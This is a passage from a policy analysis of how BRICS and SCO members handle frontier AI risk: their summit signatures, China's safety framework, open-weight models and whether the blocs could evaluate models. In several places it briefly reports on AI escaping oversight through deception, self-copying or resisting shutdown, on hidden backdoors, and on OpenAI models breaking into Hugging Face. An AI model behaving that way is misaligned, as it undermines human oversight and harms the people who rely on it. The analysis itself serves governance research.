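These steps are small, however. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. Neither government has announced a limit on frontier models or agreed to let the other check one.

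An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave gaps. Singer (2026), also at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two countries must lay the foundation for everyone else but cannot make AI safe on their own. Singer's example is that every country with biological laboratories would have to improve security at them. And if American and Chinese companies faced strict limits on training at home, some might move that work to the Gulf, where several governments are building large data centres.

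The blocs therefore probably have less effect on whether an agreement starts than on whether it spreads. Amorim still wants BRICS to respond to AI, and considers Europe and Latin America natural allies on regulation. Like the sceptics, Wong and Fedasiuk doubt that Chinese-led initiatives will produce frontier systems to rival the best American ones. But they think rules in other countries will affect which models people there use, and a large share of those models may be open ones from China.

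### The dispute over open models

BRICS leaders encouraged open-source AI in Rio, and Xi proposed at the New Delhi summit that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and language models, according to Mithun MK. Critics say that this would make later limits on AI unenforceable. That depends on whether anyone can still control a model after its developer publishes the weights.

#### What release does to control

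Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot recall the copies. If researchers then discover that the model can help design a pathogen, the developer can warn people and fix its own version, but it cannot fix the copies that others hold.

Suppose governments agreed in 2028 to prohibit models above a certain level of biological ability, but a company had already published such a model in 2027. The governments could order cloud companies to stop hosting it and websites to stop distributing it, but they could not find every private copy. Each such release before an agreement would therefore reduce what the agreement could achieve.

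Testing a model before release helps, but the results can go out of date. Users can train an open model further or connect it to new tools, and it may then do things the evaluators never saw. Evaluators therefore have to estimate what the model could do after such changes, as well as what it can do when tested.

Even so, "unenforceable" is too strong, because release mainly defeats limits on models that are already public. Governments could still limit the training of new models or require tests before publication, because at that stage the developer holds the weights. The largest models also need a lot of expensive hardware, so for a time governments could detect some large-scale use through data centres.

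#### What outsiders can learn from an open model

Defenders of openness argue that nobody should have to take a developer's word for a model's safety. Researchers who have the weights can run a model without the company's filters, study its internal workings and repeat each other's tests. They can also train it further to bring out abilities it does not normally show, which is difficult if they can only send it questions.

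Studies of political bias suggest that this defence has some merit. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese models still reflect official views on some subjects when researchers run local copies without the basic filters, which suggests the bias comes from the training itself. Wang cites work by the China Media Project on a Ugandan chatbot based on Alibaba's open Qwen-3 model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

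However, finding a fault does not fix it. Wang reports that some companies tried and failed to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model, while others did not try. A country that adopts an open model may therefore struggle to remove the model's political slant, even though a criminal could quite easily remove its safeguards against misuse. If the fault is a dangerous ability, outsiders may discover it only after the model is on thousands of computers.

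Developers could avoid this by giving independent evaluators the full weights under secure conditions before deciding whether to publish. So the argument from auditing justifies deep access for evaluators but not, by itself, access for everyone. Supporters of openness can answer that somebody has to choose the evaluators. A government that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing may prefer a model that its own experts can inspect without permission.

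Publication also gives importing countries a model that a foreign supplier cannot switch off, which no audit can provide. This is probably the larger attraction for BRICS members, given their complaints about dependence. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

The West is itself divided over open-weight models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a bitter dispute in the American AI industry in July 2026 over Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models. The White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models in the same month as the Rio statement, so American negotiators could hardly treat the blocs' encouragement of them alone as proof of bad faith.

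For less capable models, the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the loss of control, since the worst misuse would be limited. The balance is different for frontier models, because a mistake could be very harmful and irreversible. The blocs could accept tests before publication for the few most capable models and still keep most of what they want from open models.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about the blocs comes down to three questions of fact.

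Neither bloc has named frontier risk in its published texts. Critics tend to assume that members left it out because they would reject limits, while supporters tend to assume that nobody pressed them to include it. What the same governments have accepted in other forums should help decide between these explanations.

Building on the Rio wording would require people who can turn "prudence" into a test and run it. The blocs have working groups and cooperation centres, and China plans more. The supporters' case depends on some of these bodies being able to do technical work on safety. Critics suspect that these bodies exist mainly to spread Chinese technology.

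In negotiations, the blocs' members would follow China and Russia in resisting inspection if critics are right. Supporters expect poorer members to accept safety rules in return for access to AI, and think they might persuade others to do the same. If sceptics are right, each member would pursue its own interests, and China would make its main bargain directly with Washington.

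## Is silence on frontier risk a refusal? What the member states have accepted elsewhere

At a summit Britain hosted in 2023, at least five BRICS members accepted in writing that the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe. Neither BRICS nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has repeated the point. The documents these governments have signed elsewhere or written at home did not need the consent of every other bloc member, so they help to show whether the blocs' silence reflects opposition, indifference or caution.

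### Four AI summits

Britain began a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host in 2027 and the UAE in 2028. The summit declarations, like those of the blocs, are not binding. But a government that dislikes a summit text can decline to sign it without stopping the others, so a signature is better evidence of a government's own view than its acceptance of a BRICS or SCO paragraph.

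The first two AI summits were mainly about safety, unlike later ones. In the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE joined other governments in recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They wrote of misuse and "unintended issues of control", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met partly through evaluations.

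Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), and none of the ten belongs to BRICS or the SCO. India, Indonesia and the UAE joined the next day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

This is the most specific text on frontier risk that any member of the two blocs has signed at these summits. The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted a growing role for governments in promoting credible external evaluations, and planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced.

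The emphasis changed in Paris. In the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. But the only AI risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning mainly false content. China supported the statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign it, as DW (2025) reported. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation".

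| Summit text | Catastrophic risk | Evaluation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Named | Safety testing and evaluations, mainly by developers | Loss of control named as a danger to prevent |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Named as "severe risks", with examples | External evaluations and shared testing guidelines | Capacity for "meaningful human oversight" |
| Paris, 2025 | Not named | None for dangerous abilities | Not named |
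| New Delhi, 2026 | Not named | None, apart from a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Not named |

The next table compares the members of both blocs with the official country lists. The Seoul column refers to the ministerial statement, and the Paris column uses the list that Canada's government published.

| Country | Bloc | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
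| China | Both | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Both | No | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | Both | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | BRICS | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | BRICS | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia | BRICS | No | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | BRICS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | BRICS | No | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | BRICS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
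| Saudi Arabia | BRICS status unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belarus | SCO | No | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | SCO | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan | SCO | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | SCO | No | No | No | No |
| Tajikistan | SCO | No | No | No | Yes |
| Uzbekistan | SCO | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" in the table is weak evidence of refusal, because the host government decides whom to invite. Britain had little reason in 2023 to invite Russia or Iran, and Pakistan's absence from the New Delhi list probably has more to do with its relations with India than with AI. Some countries marked "yes" signed before they joined BRICS. The UAE joined after Bletchley, and Indonesia after Seoul.

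Leaving out Saudi Arabia, five of the sixteen members backed Bletchley, three Seoul, seven Paris and thirteen New Delhi. Their numbers rose mainly because the summits got bigger, with the lists growing from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi. The members made up 18 per cent of the countries at Bletchley, 11 at Seoul, 12 at Paris and 14 at New Delhi. The two tables are therefore weak evidence that the blocs' members sign once the safety content has gone.

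The absence of China and Brazil from the Seoul ministerial list is harder to explain, because both had acknowledged catastrophic risk at Bletchley six months earlier. One or both governments may have objected to the main additions at Seoul, which were external evaluations and thresholds. They may also have stayed off the list for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the wording.

### The New Delhi summit text

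Both the United States and China backed the February 2026 declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The newspaper reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had backed it. The list on the Indian foreign ministry's website has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD (a United Nations fund for farming).

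The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) mentions security but never uses the words "risk" or "safety". Its signatories called it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" more deeply, and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, good practice and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Tests for dangerous abilities could be added to the platform, but the signatories did not ask for any.

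The New Delhi text is weaker on human control than the statement BRICS leaders had accepted in Rio seven months earlier, which called for ultimate human authority over AI. Nine of the ten undisputed BRICS members endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the United States, Britain and every member of the European Union. Endorsing a text that leaves out frontier risk does not amount to refusing to deal with it, since Britain endorsed this one despite having hosted the Bletchley summit and running a government institute that tests frontier models.

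One of the working groups preparing for the New Delhi summit dealt with "safe and trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It is not known who wanted the change. The word "safety" had already gone out of favour in the West. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. The United States also withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report a few weeks before the summit ended.

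American reluctance could explain why the summit's text omitted frontier risk, so the omission is weak evidence of what BRICS members would say among themselves. The United States is not a member of BRICS, however, and India presided over both New Delhi texts of 2026. India could have put frontier risk into its draft of the BRICS declaration in September without worrying about whether Washington would sign. The published declaration suggests that it either did not try or did not succeed.

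### China's warnings at home

China has the largest AI industry in either bloc and has addressed the loss of human control over AI more clearly than any other member state. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control and for tests based on level of risk. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to set up a system for supervising AI safety. Both documents came before any BRICS or SCO leaders' text that did more than mention AI risk in passing, except the SCO's Astana Declaration, also issued in July 2024.

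#### The safety governance framework

The most detailed Chinese document is a framework from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, which has revised it every year since 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In the first version, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that in the second version the committee discussed catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth and called for "an AI safety assessment system". It added that the science of measuring such risks was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

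TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, two days after BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration. One of the framework's five principles is "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape their foresight and control. The committee nevertheless makes innovation the "first priority".

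The committee also pays new attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and gives them a separate risk-management scheme in an appendix. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the actions of such systems can now affect the physical world as well as the virtual one. Wen also confirmed that the framework is non-binding guidance, though regulators can use it as a standard when they examine a company.

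Chinese officials have described a more substantial approach to evaluation than either bloc has. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Under this approach, testing should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does.

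Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the internet regulator, was more critical in the same report, saying that China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data, find hidden backdoors in open-source components and measure the strength of safeguards. These tests are useful, but none would by itself show whether a model could help design a pathogen or resist being shut down.

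The framework is evidence against the idea that China leaves frontier risk out of joint texts because it rejects the concept. Chinese officials already had wording on loss of control that would have suited a joint text before the Rio and Tianjin summits, and they had revised it before the Bishkek and New Delhi summits. The framework is weaker evidence of what China would accept abroad, because all its checks are domestic. A government can insist on testing its own companies while refusing to show the results to anyone else.

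#### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest warning came after both blocs had held their 2026 summits. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing also warns that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself faster and faster, it might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival.

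Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* essay's language on existential risk the strongest in an outlet that authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Editors at the party journal would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership considered it absurd or harmful. The essay is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss loss of control openly, though it is neither a law nor a diplomatic commitment.

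The essay had a forerunner on *Qiushi*'s website. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote there that more and more observers regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also quoted the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong wanted leading companies everywhere to add "necessary guardrails" to their models.

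Zhong also used the incident to argue that American policy leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Chinese warnings about AI can therefore serve China's rivalry with the United States as well as safety. They may still be sincere, but they are easier to publish when the incident involves an American model.

For the blocs, Qing's advice on diplomacy matters as much as the warning. Qing lists BRICS and the SCO among the bodies that have issued declarations on AI governance, then argues that the existing system is slow, fragmented and poor at enforcement. Distrust between the great powers also makes it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Qing therefore recommends starting with easy subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and leaving the difficult ones for later.

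A diplomat who followed this advice would keep loss of control out of a BRICS draft while believing the danger was real. The New Delhi Declaration, which has passages on AI in health, energy and education, fits the pattern. But Qing does not describe how the declaration was negotiated, and other countries had their own reasons to prefer those subjects.

In the essay, Qing also wants governments to set red lines for AI and keep it "always under human control", but does not say what the red lines should be or who would check compliance. Qing defends each state's right to choose how it regulates AI, which is consistent with the blocs' usual position on sovereignty.

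Some of the pressure for a stronger Chinese position comes from researchers. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. They expect its influence to depend on how it handles domestic obstacles and growing geopolitical tension.

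### India and Brazil

India is the only country in both blocs that has endorsed all four summit texts. In January 2025, its technology minister announced a national AI safety institute, which spreads research projects among universities and other bodies. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks, alongside malicious use and bias. They rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures and do not propose a general AI law.

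India has thus recognised the danger at home and abroad, but has given it little weight in texts written for others to sign. It needed wide support at its February summit, and in September it had to hold together a group that included Iran and the UAE during a conflict in the Gulf. A dispute about AI catastrophe would not have helped with either. India was also promoting affordable computing power and public digital services, which most developing countries could support without reservations.

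Brazil chaired BRICS when the leaders adopted the Rio AI statement, less than two years after backing the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm. Its drafters could have proposed similar wording for the Rio statement, but it is unknown whether they did. Brazil's public statements at the time focused on inequality and the power of a few companies, so frontier risk was probably a low priority.

Brazilian legislators have gone further than Brazilian diplomats in one respect. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would regulate AI systems by level of risk, require human supervision of high-risk ones, and place extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines mainly in terms of damage to fundamental rights. The law would give Brazil some experience of supervising the developers of large models,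 but it would not commit the country to the view that people could lose control of one. Brazil has so far accepted that view only at Bletchley.

### Russia, the UAE, South Africa and the smaller members

Russian companies and research bodies began signing a voluntary AI ethics code in October 2021, with government support. Under a heading about controlling the recursive self-improvement of AI, the code encourages signatories to cooperate in preventing possible threats from "strong" AI, a term close to AGI, and says the state should control the use of such AI. If a member did strike out wording on frontier risk, Russia is an obvious suspect because it has not signed any summit text that names such risk, but the code complicates that inference.

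Russia has urged other BRICS members to adopt this code, so it has in effect offered the bloc a clause on very capable AI. The clause is short, requires no particular tests, and puts the state in charge, whereas a safety agreement would have to cover systems that a state had built itself and might lose control of. Still, if Russia wanted to keep the whole subject out of BRICS, it would be unlikely to promote a code that addresses it.

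The UAE has endorsed all four summit texts, including the Seoul ministers' wording on models that evade oversight. Two Emirati organisations, the company G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, as did the Chinese developer Zhipu. Signatories promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Emirati state has close ties to both Emirati signatories but did not make these promises itself. On the published record, the UAE is among the BRICS members least likely to object to a sentence on frontier risk.

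South Africa signed only the Paris statement. Its government's draft framework for a national AI policy, published in August 2024, includes "human control of technology" among its main themes, but the phrase there means AI that serves people and leaves important decisions to them. The New Delhi wording was no more demanding than that of the Paris statement, so an objection to it is unlikely to explain South Africa's absence from the New Delhi list.

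Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan endorsed only the New Delhi summit text. Kazakhstan endorsed it and also signed in Paris, and in November 2025 it adopted an AI law that mainly addresses everyday harms such as manipulation. Belarus and Pakistan appear on none of the four lists. None of these countries builds frontier models, and their governments have had little occasion to take a position on them. Most SCO members therefore have no record of accepting or rejecting the idea of frontier risk.

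### Who removed what?

A negotiating draft with its deletions marked would show whether member states had rejected language on frontier risk. Neither a draft of the blocs' AI passages nor a diplomat's account of the bargaining over them appears to be public. The officials who described the negotiations on the BRICS New Delhi Declaration to Ahmad discussed Iran and the UAE but not AI.

Changes between published texts are weak evidence of whether a member objected. The SCO leaders may have dropped their Tianjin pledge on AI from the Bishkek Declaration only to save space. India's absence from the SCO's 2025 AI statement made its objection visible, but only because India objected to the whole document and not a single phrase.

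### Opposition, indifference or caution

Opposition in principle is the least likely explanation for the silence of the five BRICS members that signed the Bletchley Declaration. They voluntarily accepted a plain sentence about catastrophic harm. All five also nominated experts to advise on the first International AI Safety Report, which discussed loss of control at length. The signatures are three years old, and governments can change their minds, as the United States has shown. But China and India have since written about loss of control in their own documents, and the UAE and Indonesia accepted more detailed wording at Seoul. Brazil is the only one of the five for which the evidence is mostly from 2023.

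BRICS as a whole may still have refused, because under its consensus rule a single member can block wording that five others would accept. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Russia and South Africa have never signed a summit text that names frontier risk, and any of them could have objected to such a sentence in a BRICS draft. In the SCO, only China and India have signed such a text, so any of the other eight members could have objected. That difference could explain why the SCO's wording on AI is weaker than that of BRICS, but so could less interest among SCO members.

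Indifference explains the silence on frontier risk with fewer assumptions than a veto does. A sentence on catastrophic risk would not help most members gain the access and influence they want, so it could be missing even if no member opposed it. Some member would also have to sponsor it, and China, the most likely to do so, has put its diplomatic effort into capacity-building and its own new organisation for AI cooperation.

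The most likely explanation is therefore low interest among most members and caution among the few that take the danger seriously. China and India both had wording they could have proposed, but both also had reasons to save their influence for other subjects. The public record does not rule out a quiet objection by Russia or another member.

Member states are more likely to object to inspections than to refuse to mention frontier risk. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. It therefore considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for both governments currently.

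China's domestic framework is compatible with that assessment, because its third-party checks can stay inside China and be supervised by Chinese regulators. China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement is also compatible with it. Governments endorsed external evaluations in that statement, although each referred only to models developed in its own jurisdiction. BRICS could adopt the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm without requiring any member to open its laboratories to foreigners.

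## Could the blocs' working groups and centres evaluate AI models?

Neither bloc appears to have a body that could evaluate a frontier model today. BRICS, the SCO and their members have set up or announced about a dozen AI centres, groups and forums since 2023, but most of these match companies with customers, train people or plan data centres. The people best placed to help are at a Chinese state institute that tests Chinese models. Some of them already present the products of a BRICS centre, although those products have little to do with safety.

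### What an evaluation requires

Suppose a BRICS centre wanted to know whether a new model could help an attacker break into the computers that run a power grid. If its testers could use only the public version, they would mostly learn how well the developer's filters work. To learn what the model itself can do, they would need a version without filters, and preferably the weights, so that they could train it further. They would need this access before release for their findings to influence the release. An open model would give them good access, but only from the day of publication.

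Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the blocs' statements might suggest, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. DeepSeek's R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so R1 needs two servers, or 16 chips. India's public pool of 38,000 chips could run more than 2,000 copies at once if all the chips were H100s. Evaluators need many copies because they repeat each task many times, and the best models of 2026 are probably larger than R1. Even so, a few hundred chips would be enough for useful work on an open model.

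Good testers are harder to find. In the power-grid case, the centre would need people who understand grid control systems and can tell a workable attack from one that only looks plausible. It would also need engineers who can get a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it tools or letting it try again after a mistake. If the testers lack these skills, the model may fail the tasks and look harmless. A bad evaluation can be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have been careful.

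The parties also have to agree on a set of tests, and on what counts as a dangerous result, before anyone sees the scores. They must keep the tasks secret, or developers could train their models on the answers. And they need a comparison, such as how far the same attacker would get with only a search engine.

If the model passes such a test, the testers have a working attack on a power grid. The centre must store its results securely and decide which members may see them. This would be awkward in both blocs, because India and Pakistan would have to trust each other with such files in the SCO, as would Iran and the UAE in BRICS.

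Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on the results, or the evaluation is only research. A developer might have to fix the model or hold it back, or a regulator might have the power to order this. Neither bloc can give orders to a company, so the duty would have to come from national law.

### What the BRICS bodies do

The table lists the main bodies in both blocs. Public accounts of them give no budgets or staff numbers.

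| Body | Start | Host or sponsor | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS AI study group | Announced August 2023 | BRICS Institute of Future Networks | Joint research on algorithms, standards and uses |
| China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center | 19 July 2024 | China | Business contacts, technology transfer, training |
| Alliance of national AI associations | December 2024 | Russia | Research contacts, regulation, market access |
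| BRICS Think Tanks Council | AI recommendations, July 2025 | BRICS members' think tanks | Advice to leaders |
| BRICS Science Academies Forum | AI statement, 2026 | Indian National Science Academy | Advice on applied AI |
| China-SCO AI cooperation centre | Planned May 2025; had a director by June 2026 | China | Training, industry and open-source services |
| SCO dialogue mechanism on AI | Proposed September 2025 | SCO members except India | Coordinating strategies, rules and standards |
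| Alem.AI, Astana | 2025 | Kazakhstan | Start-ups, training and research |
| Central Asian AI centre, Dushanbe | Planned | Tajikistan | Regional cooperation |
| Network of SCO AI centres | Proposed September 2026 | Kazakhstan | Linking universities, institutes and companies |

The study group that Xi announced in 2023 sounds the most like a research team. Jiang, who calls it the AI Research Group, says the Institute of Future Networks set it up under two declarations by BRICS communications ministers. Its remit includes standards, which could eventually lead to tests. But in describing the group, Jiang mentions no paper, standard or dataset it has produced, and such a sympathetic author would probably have mentioned one if one existed.

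The China-BRICS centre has produced more, mostly for companies. In January 2025 it opened a platform for industry contacts, technology transfer and training. That July it set up a committee of companies and released a guide to expanding abroad, along with Navigator, an AI agent that advises on foreign markets. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) reports that the centre's database covered AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions. A company might use the database to find out which rules apply in Brazil, but could not use it to find out whether its own model is dangerous. When officials at the launch spoke of "assessment", they meant rating how ready a company is to operate abroad.

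Both officials China Daily quotes work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute that tests Chinese models. One directs its AI research institute. The centre therefore has contact with people who know how to run safety tests, but so far it has turned to CAICT for market advice.

President Vladimir Putin announced the Russian-led alliance in December 2024 at AI Journey, a yearly conference in Moscow. It brings together national AI associations from BRICS and other countries, and its aims include joint research, work on regulation and access to members' markets. Its members could share testing methods, but such associations largely represent companies that make or sell AI, so they would be judging those companies' products.

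The think tanks and academies can only give advice. The BRICS Think Tanks Council's *Recommendations of the 17th BRICS Academic Forum 2025 to the Leaders* (2025) proposed shared guidelines for AI governance but no testing body, and discussed mitigating risks in general terms. It recommended that members "maintain control over their strategic digital systems", which concerns a state's independence from foreign suppliers. Its most useful idea for AI safety was a permanent technical and administrative unit for BRICS, which has no secretariat, to monitor agreements and the implementation of declarations. Though its remit would be general, such a unit could at least ask members what they had done about the Rio guidelines on AI.

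The BRICS Science Academies (2026) came closer to proposing tests. Most of their joint statement is about using AI in manufacturing, medicine, climate research, farming and disaster relief. On medicine, they warn that AI systems can be opaque, biased or poorly suited to local populations, and suggest prioritising test beds and "risk-based governance". They also suggest a BRICS research network whose tasks would include shared standards and "benchmarking of AI tools". Academies from eight BRICS members and five partner countries endorsed the statement, but none from Iran or the UAE did.

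A network that compared tools for reading chest X-rays would give scientists from these countries practice in agreeing on tests and trusting one another's results, but it would not give them access to unreleased models or experts on biological weapons or hacking.

### What the SCO bodies do

Most of the SCO's AI bodies are Chinese centres or proposals from individual members. In May 2025 China invited the other members to build an AI application centre with it. Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025) lists the centre's goals as training people, industrial cooperation and open-source services.

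By June 2026 the China-SCO centre for AI cooperation had a director, Pan Jingyu, who visited the SCO Secretariat in Beijing and said the centre came from an initiative by Xi. The SCO (2026) reported that Pan described the centre's priorities and its "scientific and technical capabilities", but gave no details of either. CADE reported that at the Bishkek summit three months later, China announced plans for an international AI application centre with SCO countries and 100 technology projects over three years. It is unclear whether the application centre is a second centre or an expansion of the first.

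China has similar centres for other fields. One for science and technology opened in Qingdao in September 2025 with ten projects in areas such as biomedicine, manufacturing and farming, according to China Daily's *China-SCO Sci-Tech Innovation Cooperation Center unveiled in Qingdao* (2025). For the SCO's 25th anniversary in June 2026, Xinhua gave examples of digital cooperation among its members: Chinese companies had helped to build a 5G network in Kyrgyzstan's large cities, a joint platform had extended remote medical consultations across Tajikistan, and Uzbekistan had brought AI into vocational training. These projects give little experience of testing AI models.

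Kazakhstan has the most ambitious AI plans in Central Asia. It opened Alem.AI in Astana in 2025, and at the Bishkek summit President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed a network of AI centres across the SCO. Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026) reported that the network would involve leading universities, research institutions and technology companies. On 20 October Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, was still arguing for it before the SCO's heads of government in Dushanbe, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Its stated purpose was to pool members' technology and expertise. The network could include a group of testers, but the published descriptions don't mention one.

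Tajikistan has promoted its plan for a Dushanbe centre together with a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in Central Asia, which SCO leaders welcomed in their 2025 statement on AI. Little public information is available on what the centre would do, but the country's new AI strategy may give some idea. Khovar's *Tajikistan Adopts AI Development Strategy Through 2040, Proposes SCO Cooperation* (2026) lists the strategy's subjects as public administration, health care, farming, environmental protection and information security.

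### The data-centre concept

The most substantial SCO plan is the concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry. The heads of the members' digital agencies approved it in Bishkek on 27 April 2026, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum open* (2026). K-News lists it among the documents the heads of state signed on 1 September.

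The SCO does not appear to have published the text of the concept. Its account of the April meeting gives three reasons for building the infrastructure: technological sovereignty, resilient digital services and putting scientific results to use. Officials were mainly worried about dependence on foreign suppliers and gave no sign that any part of the concept concerns testing, although only the full text could settle this.

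The infrastructure could still be useful to evaluators. Kazakhstan is building a 50-megawatt facility, the first in what it calls Data Center Valley, according to *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region*, from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 50 megawatts could power about 35,000 of them. One per cent of those, 350 chips, could run more than 20 copies of R1. If SCO members build anything on this scale, they could set aside computing power for tests while giving up very little of their capacity.

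Members could also require the operators of these data centres to report unusually large training runs. This would be a useful precaution even in a country with no evaluators of its own, but the SCO has not mentioned it in public.

The SCO can create permanent bodies with written rules when its members want them. K-News reports that on the day the leaders signed the data-centre concept, they also signed regulations for a centre to counter security threats and for the executive committee of an anti-drug centre. Its list of signed documents includes no similar regulations for an AI body, although the unpublished AI memorandum might provide for one.

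### How close they come

The table shows the nearest thing that either bloc has to each requirement.

| Requirement | BRICS | SCO |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Open models only; no reported agreement with a developer | The same |
| Computing power | National resources; no shared pool reported | Planned regional data centres |
| Expert testers | CAICT staff in contact with the China-BRICS centre | None reported |
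| Agreed test set | The academies' proposal for benchmarking | A promise by nine members to coordinate technical standards |
| Secure handling of results | A security channel for the financial sector | An information-security plan for 2026 to 2028 |
| Duty to act on results | None | None |

Only computing power looks easy to obtain. The entries on secure handling are generous, because they count two cybersecurity arrangements that neither bloc has said it would use for AI test results.

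Neither bloc has reported a joint evaluation of an AI model, a shared benchmark or an exchange of information on AI incidents. Some of this work may have happened in private, especially between security services. However, a centre that publicises a market-advice agent would presumably also publicise a safety test. The Bishkek AI forum in April 2026 had "trust" in its title, but the SCO describes it as a place to discuss the practical use of AI.

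Members also disagree about which risks they would test for. *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) lists a lack of consensus on AI's potential risks among the obstacles to cooperation. This is a serious problem for a shared test set, because a government worried mainly about unfair lending decisions will not want to pay for experts on pathogens.

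### The Fudan team's plan

The Fudan team recommends that BRICS adopt common guidelines for "AI Security Assessment and Certification", with jointly developed tools for identifying risks across borders and platforms for responding to emergencies. It proposes a security network to help members with less capacity, which would draw on Russia's controls over where companies store data, South Africa's system for auditing government cloud services and China's AI standards. The team also wants permanent working groups, exchanges of regulatory staff and a dialogue committee with clear milestones "to avoid empty talk".

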